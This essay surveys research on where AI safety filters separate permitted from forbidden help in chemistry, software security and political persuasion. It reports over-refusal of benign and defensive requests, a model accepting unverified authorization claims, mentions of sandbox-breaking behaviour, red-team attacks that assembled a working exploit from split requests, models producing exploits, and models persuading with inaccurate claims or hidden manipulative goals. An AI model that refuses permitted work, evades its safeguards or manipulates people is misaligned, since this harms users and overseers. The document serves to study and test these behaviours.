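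Defendants have repeatedly argued that "substantially similar" is too vague for a criminal law. Felman, Yanes and Breslow (2024) made this case to the Supreme Court for two clients in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, stating that scientists agree the phrase has no scientific meaning when applied to chemical structure. They wrote as advocates, but some judges have also acknowledged the difficulty. In 2015 Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals court judge, said that what exactly the phrase means for chemicals was "an open question." The Fourth Circuit quoted him in *United States v. Larson* (2018), published by FindLaw, but rejected the challenge. Because the defendant hadn't raised the point at trial, the court asked only whether settled law showed a clear error, and found that it did not.

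Other courts have rejected the argument more directly. In *Lawton*, the Second Circuit followed its earlier ruling that the phrase is not unconstitutionally vague. The test is whether a statute defines an offence with "sufficient definiteness that ordinary people can understand what conduct is prohibited". The Ninth Circuit reached the same conclusion in 2015 for the case before it, in a ruling that does not bind later courts. It relied partly on the requirement that prosecutors prove the defendant knew he was dealing with analogues. The Supreme Court had said earlier that year, in *McFadden v. United States*, that such a requirement reduces concerns about vagueness.

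The courts have thus accepted a legal boundary with no numerical threshold. A jury can do without one because it judges a single substance, hears from chemists, who may disagree, and considers what the defendant knew. An automatic filter has to apply some threshold to every molecule it receives, usually with no evidence about the user.

In *ChemGuard-MS*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well a numerical threshold would have predicted past decisions to control new drugs. Their program compared each controlled compound with those that regulators had listed on earlier dates, using structural similarity and basic physical properties. The researchers set the threshold so that about 5% of ordinary compounds would trigger a false alarm.

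The program flagged 57 of 58 new compounds (98.3%) whose core already appeared in a controlled compound, but only 33 of 49 (67.3%) whose core did not. It could not score another 25 because there were too few earlier compounds to compare them with. Adding predictions of the compounds' biological activity gained one detection and lost two. Similarity to known drugs appears to be a good way to catch close variants, but it works much less well for drugs with a new core. These results also reflect what regulators chose to control, which is not quite the same as what is dangerous.

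### Do models refuse harmless molecules that resemble dangerous ones?

If structural similarity confused AI models, they would probably refuse requests about harmless molecules more often when those molecules resemble dangerous ones. Two studies from 2026 tested for this effect, and neither found strong evidence of it.

In *SafeMol*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to withhold laboratory procedures for hazardous molecules while still answering legitimate questions. The models accept both text and a diagram-like description of a molecule. With one model, the training cut the share of harmful requests that produced a usable procedure from 38% to zero for text alone, and from 66% to zero when the request included the molecular description. However, of the 122 test requests about procedures for benign molecules, the retrained model refused 19 with text alone and 13 with the molecular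 description, while the original model had refused none.

The researchers then calculated how similar each benign molecule was to the hazardous ones in the training data, using Tanimoto similarity.

| Model's response to the benign molecule | Average similarity | Median similarity | Highest similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Refused | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.64 |

The researchers concluded that over-refusal was not strongly correlated with similarity. The averages are weak evidence for this, because there were so few refusals and the researchers published no correlation coefficient. At least one refused molecule was far more similar to a hazardous one than any molecule in the answered group. Most of the benign molecules were very different from any hazardous one, so the comparison provides little evidence about close neighbours.

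The wording of the request had a clearer effect. When the researchers kept the same benign molecules but used six instructions the model had not seen in training, over-refusal rose from 15.6% to 30.3% for text and from 10.7% to 24.6% with the molecular description. At least one of the new instructions sounded suspicious in itself, which may account for part of the increase.

The audit by Shao and colleagues is larger and includes closer neighbours. They asked 22 models for practical help with 200 reference compounds that had shown no activity in any of at least six toxicity tests. Half had a Tanimoto similarity between 0.40 and 0.70 to the nearest compound in a collection of risky ones, and the other half were below 0.30. The models refused 5.4% of requests about the more similar half and 6.8% about the less similar half. If resemblance caused over-refusal, the more similar half should have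 had the higher rate.

The models refused 22.1% of similar requests about 100 high-risk compounds, so they did react to the compounds themselves. But recognising that a compound was regulated did not reliably lead a model to withhold help. The models gave substantive help in 73.2% of cases where they had mentioned the compound's legal status in a separate answer and in 77.8% of cases where they had not, a difference well within the study's margin of error.

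In SafetyPairs, by contrast, the model the researchers examined made more mistakes on pairs of pictures that its encoder represented similarly. The chemistry studies measured similarity with standard structural features, not the models' own representations, so they could have missed a comparable effect. Another possibility is that the models recognise the names and structures of well-known dangerous compounds and make little use of chemical resemblance.

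A third test gives some support to that second explanation. Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026), in *onepot-Bench 0*, included a set of questions called SynthRefusal, which measures whether models help with benign targets and refuse controlled ones. The score is

*A* = √(*c* × *q*)

where *c* is the share of benign requests that the model answers and *q* is its average refusal rate across the controlled categories. A model that answers 90% of benign requests and refuses 80% of controlled ones scores √0.72, or about 85%. Refusing everything gives a score of 0, and so does refusing nothing.

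On 282 benign and established controlled targets, GPT-5.5 scored about 85% and Claude Fable 5 about 84%. Muse Spark 1.1 scored only 23% because it refused nearly all the benign requests as well, and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored close to zero because it refused almost nothing. On 201 designer drugs, most of which are less familiar relatives of controlled substances, GPT-5.5's score fell to about 67%, while Fable 5's fell only to about 80%.

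The researchers suggest that GPT-5.5 recognises known molecules without assessing the risk of new ones. That is plausible, but part of the fall may be because the designer-drug set includes some compounds that are not controlled, and a model loses points for helping with those too. The score also leaves out responses that revealed some chemistry before ending in a refusal, so a model with a high score may still have disclosed some information.

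### The same molecule, a different request

Structural similarity can't separate two requests about the same molecule. A rule that forbids instructions for making a controlled drug can permit answers about what the drug does or how to treat an overdose. SafeMol's training data reflected this distinction, and the retrained model refused only 1% of the legitimate questions about hazardous molecules.

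Shao and colleagues built a filter that evaluates the molecule and the request separately. One part checks the compound against official lists and measures its similarity to controlled compounds. The other part classifies the request as seeking a description, safety advice, help making or altering the compound, or help obtaining it. Requests for descriptions or safety advice pass whatever the compound is, while requests for help making, altering or obtaining it pass only if the first part finds no problem.

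In a test with 492 compounds and 64 types of request, the filter blocked or held for review every request to make or obtain a high-risk compound. It allowed 98.3% of requests for descriptions and safety advice. It withheld answers to 25.1% of requests to make or obtain reference compounds, mostly because someone needed to check a compound's identity or source. Similarity and the other numerical checks accounted for about 4 of those 25.1 percentage points.

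All of the requests for descriptions that the filter wrongly restricted came from two types with practical vocabulary, such as questions about a form for approving the purchase of a sample. This resembles the lexical overfitting that XSTest found in language models. The researchers had examined the wording of the requests during development, so the filter would probably make more mistakes with requests from real users.

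### Designing a molecule and making it

In a demonstration published in 2022, researchers at a drug-design company changed their software's scoring to favour predicted toxicity instead of penalising it, and the software generated designs for thousands of potentially lethal molecules. They made a small change to the system rather than to an output, so the demonstration does not show that only a small edit separates a medicine from a poison.

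A proposed structure is also only an early step toward a usable substance. Campbell, Herington and White (2026), in *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, describe misuse as a chain of barriers. Someone with a design must still plan the synthesis, acquire materials and equipment, make and purify the substance, produce enough of it, test it and deploy it. The difficulty of each step depends on the person's expertise and resources. Brackmann and colleagues also caution against reading too much into the 2022 demonstration, because a new molecule would require new production methods.

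Structural similarity therefore doesn't measure how much work is left. Two molecules can share nearly all their features and need very different amounts of work to produce. A correct drawing of a molecule and a complete laboratory procedure for making it concern the same structure, but the procedure removes far more of the work. Rules based on how much an output lowers the barrier to harm would treat the two differently, unlike a rule based only on the molecule.

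The remaining parts of onepot-Bench show that models are much better at describing molecules than at predicting what happens in a laboratory. The best models answered about 96% of questions about basic molecular properties correctly, but did considerably worse at predicting whether ordinary reactions from the company's laboratory had succeeded. A simple statistical model beat every language model in seven of the eight reaction types, and Claude Opus 5 beat it in the eighth. When the models chose which of two catalysts had worked, none did significantly better than chance on 95 pairs.

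The comparison somewhat favours the statistical model, which had trained on the company's private data. The language models also had no laboratory to test and correct their ideas. Wang, Tyrin and Boiko work for Onepot AI, which runs an automated laboratory and has a commercial interest in such data being valuable. Even so, the results are a reason not to treat knowledge of structures as a measure of practical ability.

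### Censoring chemical data

The defences described so far try to control a finished model's answers, so they offer little protection if someone can download chemical data and train a model without safeguards. Campbell and colleagues therefore tested a way to publish a dataset while hiding the relation between structure and effect for its most sensitive entries.

The simplest option is to delete the sensitive entries, much as a developer might remove cyberattack material from a language model's training data. This often failed for chemical predictions. When 10% or 50% of the data counted as sensitive, deleting that part did not make a model less accurate on sensitive molecules, because the model could extrapolate from the rest.

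The more effective method keeps each sensitive entry and its original measurement but replaces the molecule with a structurally similar one. A model trained on the altered data learns a false relation between structure and property. The strength of the protection depends on how much the replacement differs from the original, measured by Tanimoto similarity. Campbell and colleagues also tried adding random errors to the measurements, but this tended to worsen predictions for both sensitive and ordinary molecules.

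They tested the method on lipophilicity, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous property, and treated the molecules with the highest values as sensitive. Accuracy here means how well a model's ranking of new molecules matches the true ranking. A 100% loss of accuracy means the ranking is no better than random, and a larger loss means it is slightly reversed. The table shows the results with the strongest alteration.

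| Share of the data treated as sensitive | Accuracy lost on sensitive molecules | Accuracy lost on other molecules |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 12% |
| 50% | 77% | 38% |
| 90% | 113% | 60% |

The method thus loses fairly little accuracy when a small part of a dataset is sensitive, but a great deal when most of it is. That loss can itself affect safety, because researchers use toxicity predictions to avoid harming people by accident. The alteration also works less well for small molecules, which have fewer similar molecules to serve as replacements.

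The protection weakens if someone obtains some of the original data. When 90% of the dataset was sensitive, retraining on about a tenth of the unaltered sensitive entries restored most of the accuracy. When 50% or less was sensitive, replacing molecules held up better than the other methods. Campbell and colleagues intend the method to hinder individuals and small groups rather than governments, which could produce their own data.

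Nobody has yet shown that these results apply to toxicity. The method assumes that sensitive and ordinary molecules occupy separate regions of chemical space, and Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold for every property. The assumption fails near an activity cliff, where a potent molecule and a nearly inactive one are close together. Altering the data enough to hide the potent molecule would probably also spoil predictions about the nearly inactive one.

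## Program code, where defence and attack share most of their text

Software has an equivalent of the activity cliff. Removing one line that checks the size of a file can leave a program open to attack, and restoring the line makes it safe again. Defenders and attackers also write and study much of the same code, so even a filter that analysed every program perfectly might not identify which requests to allow.

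### From a flaw to a working exploit

A *vulnerability* is a mistake in a program that lets someone make the program do things its owner did not intend. For example, a photo viewer may fail to check whether a picture fits into the memory set aside for it. A *patch* is a change that removes the mistake, here perhaps a line or two that rejects oversized pictures. A *proof of concept* is an input or short program that demonstrates the mistake, such as a picture that crashes the viewer. A *working exploit* uses the mistake to gain something, such as private files or control of someone else's computer.

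Defenders need proofs of concept too. A developer who has written a patch will often keep the oversized picture as a test, to check that it crashes only the unpatched viewer. An attacker can start from the same picture. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards, describes a public benchmark called ExploitGym that works this way. For each of 869 real vulnerabilities, an AI agent has to produce a working exploit from the vulnerable source code and an input that triggers the flaw, the same materials a developer would want when fixing it.

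A patch can also help attackers, since it reveals where the mistake was. In another benchmark, ExploitBench, the model gets a vulnerable version of the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, together with the patch. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 produced full exploits in 222 of 410 runs.

### Functions before and after a security fix

Every security fix leaves two versions of the same code, one vulnerable and one repaired, so researchers can collect minimal pairs in large numbers. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) does this for functions, the named blocks of code that each do one job. Its dataset, PrimeVul, merges four older collections of security fixes and removes the duplicates. A function counts as vulnerable only if the fix changed no other function, or if a national vulnerability database identified it in its description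 of the flaw. In manual checks of 50 functions each, 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% from the second were correct, compared with 25% to 60% for older datasets with automatic labels.

PrimeVul contains 5,480 pairs in which the flawed and fixed versions of the code share at least 80% of their text. As with the picture pairs in SafetyPairs, each pair gives only an upper limit on the size of the smallest edit, because a fix may also change code unrelated to the flaw.

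A model gets a pair right only if it flags the vulnerable version and clears the repaired one. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, got 12.9% of the pairs right, compared with 22.7% for random guessing. It flagged both versions in 54.3% of pairs and cleared both in 24.5%. Ding and colleagues also trained a small model to represent vulnerable and safe code less similarly, but its share of correct pairs rose only from 1.6% to 2.3%. They concluded that the training could not help much because the model had not learned to recognise the flaws.

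Newer models have made little progress on this kind of test. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) tested seven models with the same instructions on six collections of pairs. The models judged both versions correctly in 6% to 25% of pairs. On PrimeVul, Grok 4.3 reached 18%, Claude Opus 4.8 9% and GPT-5.2 8%. The table shows results for four of the models on the largest collection, a sample of 1,000 pairs.

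| Model | Both right (%) | Both flagged (%) | Both cleared (%) | Both wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4 | 53.0 | 17.9 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7 | 44.3 | 23.7 | 11.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7 | 53.3 | 27.1 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1 | 81.9 | 5.1 | 1.9 |

A model that scores below 25% may still distinguish the two versions better than a coin toss, which would get both right in 25% of the pairs but also both wrong in 25%. A model that flags each function with probability *p*, regardless of the code, gets *p*(1 − *p*) of the pairs right and the same share exactly backwards. Blind flagging at GPT-5.2's rate of about 88% would get roughly 10% right and 10% backwards. GPT-5.2 got 11.1% right and only 1.9% backwards. The 9.2-point difference is evidence that the edit had some influence on its verdicts. For 37 of the 68 models in the full study, which included 61 smaller open models,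 this difference was indistinguishable from zero.

Most verdicts therefore depended on the text that the two versions share. This is another case of over-invariance.

The models do hold some information about the edit internally. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six open models, and these ranked the vulnerable version as riskier in about 81% of pairs. The models' own verdicts did so in 50% to 57% of pairs, counting ties as half. However, ranking two versions is easier than judging one alone, and the classifiers relied partly on code that patches add, so they may have learned to recognise patches more than unsafe code.

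Some of the pairs may also be impossible to judge from the function alone. As Ding and colleagues point out, another part of the program may already check the input, which would make a dangerous-looking function harmless. *AEGIS* (2026) describes a detection system that therefore starts from the whole project, copying the code as it stood at each fix and mapping how the function connects to the rest.

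False alarms are common outside paired tests as well. Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, found that six leading models wrongly flagged between 10% and 50% of safe functions. AI systems can still be good at finding flaws. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own benchmark, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. But a rediscovery rate doesn't measure the separate skill of recognising that a flaw has been fixed.

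### Why repaired code is a stand-in

Both functions in a PrimeVul pair are permitted. A user may ask a model to explain the vulnerable version, and asking for the repaired version is ordinary maintenance. Cybersecurity rules mostly restrict what people do with a flaw. The paired datasets therefore measure the gap between vulnerable and repaired code, which is only a proxy for the gap between permitted and forbidden help.

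The substitute is still useful because it tests whether a model notices a small edit that changes what code can do. A filter that cannot notice such edits would probably also have trouble telling a harmless test from a slightly longer exploit, though its error could be much smaller there if exploits have obvious features that missing checks lack.

A direct measurement would need pairs of programs, each a permitted defensive test and a forbidden exploit for the same flaw that differ as little as possible. No public dataset of such pairs appears to exist, and publishing one would mean publishing a collection of exploits. *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code* (2026) compares 3,789 PrimeVul pairs by the similarity of their encoder representations and by changes in the code's grammatical structure. Researchers with a private collection of tests and exploits could apply both measures to it.

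### How often models refuse defenders

Studies of refusals come closer to the policy line because they examine the help people ask for. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 conversations from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests came from authorised defenders, so every refusal was an over-refusal. The researchers also counted answers that were too general to act on.

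The three models, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%. The models most often refused requests to secure systems in advance (43.8%) and analyse malicious software (34.3%), and never refused requests to read activity logs.

Requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the rest. This resembles the lexical overfitting in XSTest, but Campbell, Kale and colleagues think the models reacted to a broader resemblance to harmful requests. A classifier given only whether a request contained alarming words or a claim of authorization predicted refusals poorly, scoring 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while one that used an encoder's representation of the whole request scored 0.83. Part of that difference arises because few requests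 contained an alarming word (about 5%, as the published rates imply), so those words could not have explained most of the refusals.

Surprisingly, models refused more often when users said that they were defenders or were taking part in an official competition (21.8%) than when they did not (11.6%). One possible reason is that attackers often make such claims falsely, so models have learned to distrust them. Another is that users mentioned their authorization mainly when a request was sensitive.

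To check this, the researchers removed the claims from refused prompts, and the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%. That supports the first explanation, although some refused prompts might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. The study's highest rate, 50% for requests with both an alarming word and a claim of authorization, is very weak evidence because the published rates imply only about ten such requests.

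The figures for harmful requests come from newer models and from tests that developers commissioned. The security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1 with 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones. According to Anthropic, the attacker obtained useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. Another contractor, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could have turned into a weapon. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked more defensive coding than Claude Opus 5's, but much less than Fable 5's.

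Together, these results do not show how well models separate defence from attack. The competition study covers only legitimate requests to models from 2024, while Gray Swan and 10a Labs tested a 2026 model for harmful or risky answers. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* proposes testing agents under both benign and adversarial conditions. That would help, but the legitimate and harmful requests would also need to be closely matched.

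### Where Anthropic draws the line

Anthropic's written categories for Fable 5, which the first section introduced, come with lists of tasks. The table gives examples of each.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, writing or debugging malware, evading security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development, finding flaws that other available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
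| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Often allow, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Secure coding, fixing known flaws, responding to attacks, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

Where the line falls can depend on the task, the target or what other tools can do. Studying malware is benign but debugging it is prohibited, even though both involve the same program. Security tests of industrial control systems, telephone networks and payment systems are on the high-risk list because of their targets. A bug that only Fable 5 could find is in the high-risk category, but it moves to low-risk once other models can find it too, even if the code hasn't changed.

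With Fable 5.1, Anthropic added a distinction based on the form of the code. It lets everyone use the model to search source code for vulnerabilities but blocks the same search in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies usually distribute software. A program has the same flaw in either form. The reasoning is that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often do not, so the form of the code helps indicate who is asking. Anthropic acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons to examine compiled programs.

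Anthropic writes that the question separating legitimate from harmful cases in the high-risk category is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, still blocks authorised break-in tests and exploit generation for the general public. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of wider access for which vetted professionals can apply.

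### The case that authorization decides

Suppose a bank hires a tester to break into its systems, and a criminal wants to break into them too. Both could use the same exploit. The bank's contract makes the tester's work legitimate, but nothing in the program records the contract. Any measure that compares only the two programs returns a distance of zero, as it did for photographs that differ only in consent.

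A filter could ask users whether they have permission, but anyone can say yes. The models in the competition study refused more often after such a claim, which penalised honest defenders. Anthropic found the opposite weakness in Mythos 5.1, which accepted authorization claims it could not verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. Neither behaviour depends on whether the permission is real. If the decision depends on authorization, the evidence has to come from outside the conversation, such as a check of the user's identity and employer.

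This argument is convincing for exploits and penetration tests, but it does not cover all security work. Anthropic's general rules permit anyone to fix a known flaw. They also prohibit some techniques that defenders regularly use, such as evading security software, because the potential for harm is so high. Authorization makes no difference to either kind of task and matters only for those in between.

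### The case for judging the output

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, argue that refusals should depend on the technical content of a request rather than the user's stated intent. They rate each request on five dimensions: how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how much harm the attack could do, how technically complex the work is, how much it would help defenders, and how often legitimate users need it. An organisation can then decide how much risk to accept for a given benefit. They object to bans on whole topics because these obstruct defenders and are unreliable when someone disguises a request or splits it up.

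Some of the differences that matter are visible in the output. An input that crashes the program is closer to a complete attack than an explanation of the flaw is, and an exploit that takes control is closer still. An exploit that works every time is more dangerous than one that works by luck. Code that contains the address of a particular company's server also differs from code that runs only against a test copy, although adding the address may be a very small edit.

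Benchmarks already measure the first two properties. ExploitBench awards up to 16 marks for successive steps between reaching the flawed code and taking full control. It also reruns each exploit under randomly varied conditions, so one that depends on a lucky guess fails. The marks are a rough measure of how much of the attack an output leaves unfinished.

How much work remains after a given grade depends heavily on the tools available. In a test based on crashes in the Firefox browser, models received half marks for partial control and full marks for a working exploit. Opus 5 earned at least half marks in 218 of 250 attempts and produced full exploits in 131 of those, or 60%. Mythos 5 earned at least half marks in 225 attempts and produced full exploits in 221 of those, or 98%. In this test, someone with unrestricted access to Mythos 5 could therefore almost always turn partial control into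 a working exploit. The test left out some of the browser's normal protections, so a real attack would have needed more work.

The gap was still wide when the model had to find its own flaw in fully patched software. Mythos 5.1 caused at least a crash in 78.7% of attempts on roughly 830 starting points, but it reached the top grade on only 17 targets. A rule that permits crashes but forbids complete exploits would therefore leave a large gap for some flaws and a small one for others.

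Judging each output separately can also miss an attack assembled from answers that may each look harmless, a weakness Glukhov and colleagues identified for filters in general. A contractor that spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 never obtained a working exploit from it alone. In four sessions, however, the testers got one by combining material from Fable 5.1 with the work of a weaker model. Anthropic's policy permitted the individual requests.

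A filter can therefore use completeness, reliability and targeting to help separate explanations and simple tests from finished attack tools, but not to decide who may have a finished tool. Even where the difference is visible in the output, the existing grades count technical milestones, and there appears to be no published measurement of how many edits or hours of work separate a permitted test from a forbidden exploit. None of these studies tests whether a model's refusals begin at the milestone its developer intends.

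## Persuasion, where the same words can be permitted or forbidden

In security work, whether someone may have an exploit can depend on a contract that isn't part of the code. Rules on persuasion depend on facts outside the text even more often. Most of them let an AI system argue for a conclusion but forbid it to manipulate people, and an honest argument can use the same words as a manipulative one. The difference may be whether a claim is true, whether readers know who is behind it, or how it affects their choices.

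### What the rules test

The European Union's AI Act has prohibited harmful manipulation since February 2, 2025, according to Radel-Cormann's *Prohibited AI practices* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban, in Article 5(1)(a), applies only when several conditions are all met. The AI system being sold or used must deploy subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must lead people to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and this must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

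The European Commission published guidelines on the ban two days after it took effect. They are non-binding because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025). The guidelines contrast manipulation with "lawful persuasion", which may appeal to emotion as well as reason but explains what the system is for and how it works, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Personalised advertising is also "not inherently manipulative" unless it uses the banned techniques, according to the passage quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

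An operator can break the ban without intending to manipulate anyone. But the guidelines do not prohibit a chatbot from misleading a user with something the model made up by mistake, if the provider has warned that such errors happen. The same false sentence can therefore be inside or outside the ban, depending on how it came about and what the provider told users.

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. This ban also requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm. One example in the guidelines is an algorithm that targets people in low-income postcodes with advertisements for predatory financial products. The same advertisement might fall outside this ban if it reached only wealthy readers.

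Google DeepMind uses a broader definition to test its models. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines rational persuasion as influence that has transparent goals and offers relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Under this definition, an attempt at manipulation is harmful even if it fails, whereas the EU ban requires significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it. The researchers explain the difference by saying that, before releasing a model, a developer can observe what the model writes more reliably than how the writing will affect people.

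Other developers' rules can be much narrower. The election category of Meta's guard model Llama Guard 3 covers only factually incorrect information about electoral systems and processes, so it leaves out targeted political persuasion.

The table lists the main tests and how far a filter could apply each one to a single message.

| Test | Where it appears | Can a filter read it from the message? |
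|---|---|---|
| Truth | The EU's ban on deceptive techniques, DeepMind's definition, Llama Guard 3 | Partly. The claim is visible, but checking it usually takes outside evidence |
| Concealment | The EU's account of lawful persuasion, DeepMind's requirement of transparent goals | Partly. A disclosure is visible, but a hidden sponsor is not |
| Exploitation of weakness | Article 5(1)(b), DeepMind's definition | Partly. Pressure may be visible, but the reader's age or poverty usually is not |
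| Effect on choice | Both EU bans | No. It depends on the reader |
| Scale | One of the factors the guidelines use to decide whether harm is significant | No. One message does not show how many others exist |

### Explaining an event or arguing about it

A developer can avoid most of these tests by drawing the line between types of request. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, consider assistants, such as a civics tutor, that should answer factual questions about politics but refuse to write propaganda or targeted persuasion. To teach a model this distinction, they generated pairs of prompts about the same event or institution that differ in what the user wants. In one pair, the permitted prompt is a question about the Australian Border Force's role in a 2020 refugee policy, and the forbidden one is an instruction to argue that the agency's enforcement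 of the policy was malicious.

Training on refusals alone made the model far too cautious. The original Qwen3-8B refused 9.5% of requests for political persuasion and 2% of XSTest's safe prompts. After one version of this training, it refused 84.8% of the persuasion requests but also 74% of the safe prompts.

In a separate comparison, the researchers added about 5,000 permitted prompts from such pairs to the training data, along with the model's own answers. Training a model on its own output is called self-distillation. They then tested the model on 1,539 pairs from another source.

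| Training data | Permitted prompts refused (%) | Forbidden prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Without the permitted prompts | 32.94 | 91.88 |
| With the permitted prompts | 4.16 | 87.72 |

With the added data, the model answered about 443 more permitted prompts and refused 64 fewer forbidden ones. López-Ávila and colleagues did not report how often it got both prompts in a pair right, but their figures imply that it did so in at most 67% of pairs without the added data and at least 84% with it. When they repeated three other training runs with a different random seed, refusals of forbidden prompts varied by up to 3.1 percentage points. The drop of about 4 points in refusals is therefore not much larger than ordinary variation, but the gain of nearly 29 points in permitted prompts answered clearly is.

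A second model also improved but remained more cautious. Its over-refusal on the pairs fell from 82% to 28.7%, and its refusals of forbidden prompts fell from 85.3% to 81%. In the matching run with Qwen3-8B, over-refusal on XSTest stayed at 13.2%. The added prompts changed where the model drew the line on the political pairs without making it less sensitive to alarming words in general.

These pairs are far from minimal in word edits. The two prompts about the Border Force share little except the names, and the instruction to argue a case identifies the forbidden one. The results show that a model can learn a boundary that is visible in the request, which is easier than recognising manipulation. An open argument that a policy was malicious is ordinary political speech and would not normally meet the conditions of the EU ban. López-Ávila and colleagues describe the choice of boundary as a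 normative decision for each deployment, not an objective fact.

### Persuasion and accuracy

The largest experiments suggest that a filter that tries to detect manipulation by looking for emotional pressure would miss much of the most effective persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom to discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

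Talking with a model changed opinions more than reading a message it wrote. GPT-4o was 2.94 points (41%) more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word text, and GPT-4.5 was 3.60 points (52%) more persuasive. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained.

The researchers also gave the models different instructions on how to persuade. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from psychology, reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's own experiences, did worse than the simple instruction. Tailoring the argument to personal information about the participant added only 0.43 points on average.

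The most persuasive approach therefore looks like rational persuasion, but much of the evidence was wrong. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, an automated checker rated 62% of its claims accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The table shows how four other changes affected persuasion and accuracy.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims rated accurate (percentage points) |
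|---|---|---|
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Having a second model choose the reply likely to persuade most (Llama models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.26, not significant | +4.89 |
| Telling Llama-3.1-405B to use made-up information | −0.73, not significant | −2.51 |

The two changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The last row, however, suggests that the false claims were a by-product, because more fabrication brought no extra persuasion. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims also did not predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. If the false claims were a by-product, a rule against them might barely hinder an honest campaigner, but it would also leave most of a model's persuasive power in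 place.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. Conversations using that combination contained 22.1 checkable claims on average, 29.7% of them inaccurate, or roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation. The average conversation contained 5.6 checkable claims, 16% of them inaccurate, or roughly one.

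Such figures come from paid participants who had agreed to talk about politics, and people may be less willing to have long political discussions with a chatbot in ordinary life. The most advanced models in the experiments date from May 2025 or earlier. Hackenburg and colleagues expected that AI might come to outperform even elite human persuaders because it can produce so much information so quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has since tested AI against competitive debaters, including four world champions, and reports that AI was more persuasive.

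### Manipulative wording and its effect

Akbulut and colleagues looked for manipulation in the wording itself. Their nine studies had 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, who made choices about public policy, investments or food supplements. About a third read cards with one-sided information. The rest talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them toward one option. In half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative techniques. In the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent information.

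An automated judge then searched the public-policy conversations for eight cues, such as appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses when the model was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was not.

Using more than three times as many cues did not reliably bring more success. On public policy, both kinds of conversation changed beliefs and willingness to sign a petition more than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. The instruction to manipulate did strengthen more participants' existing beliefs about investments and reverse more of their preferences about supplements. In exploratory analyses, appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change of belief, and maligning other groups with more, but the cues may not have caused these differences.

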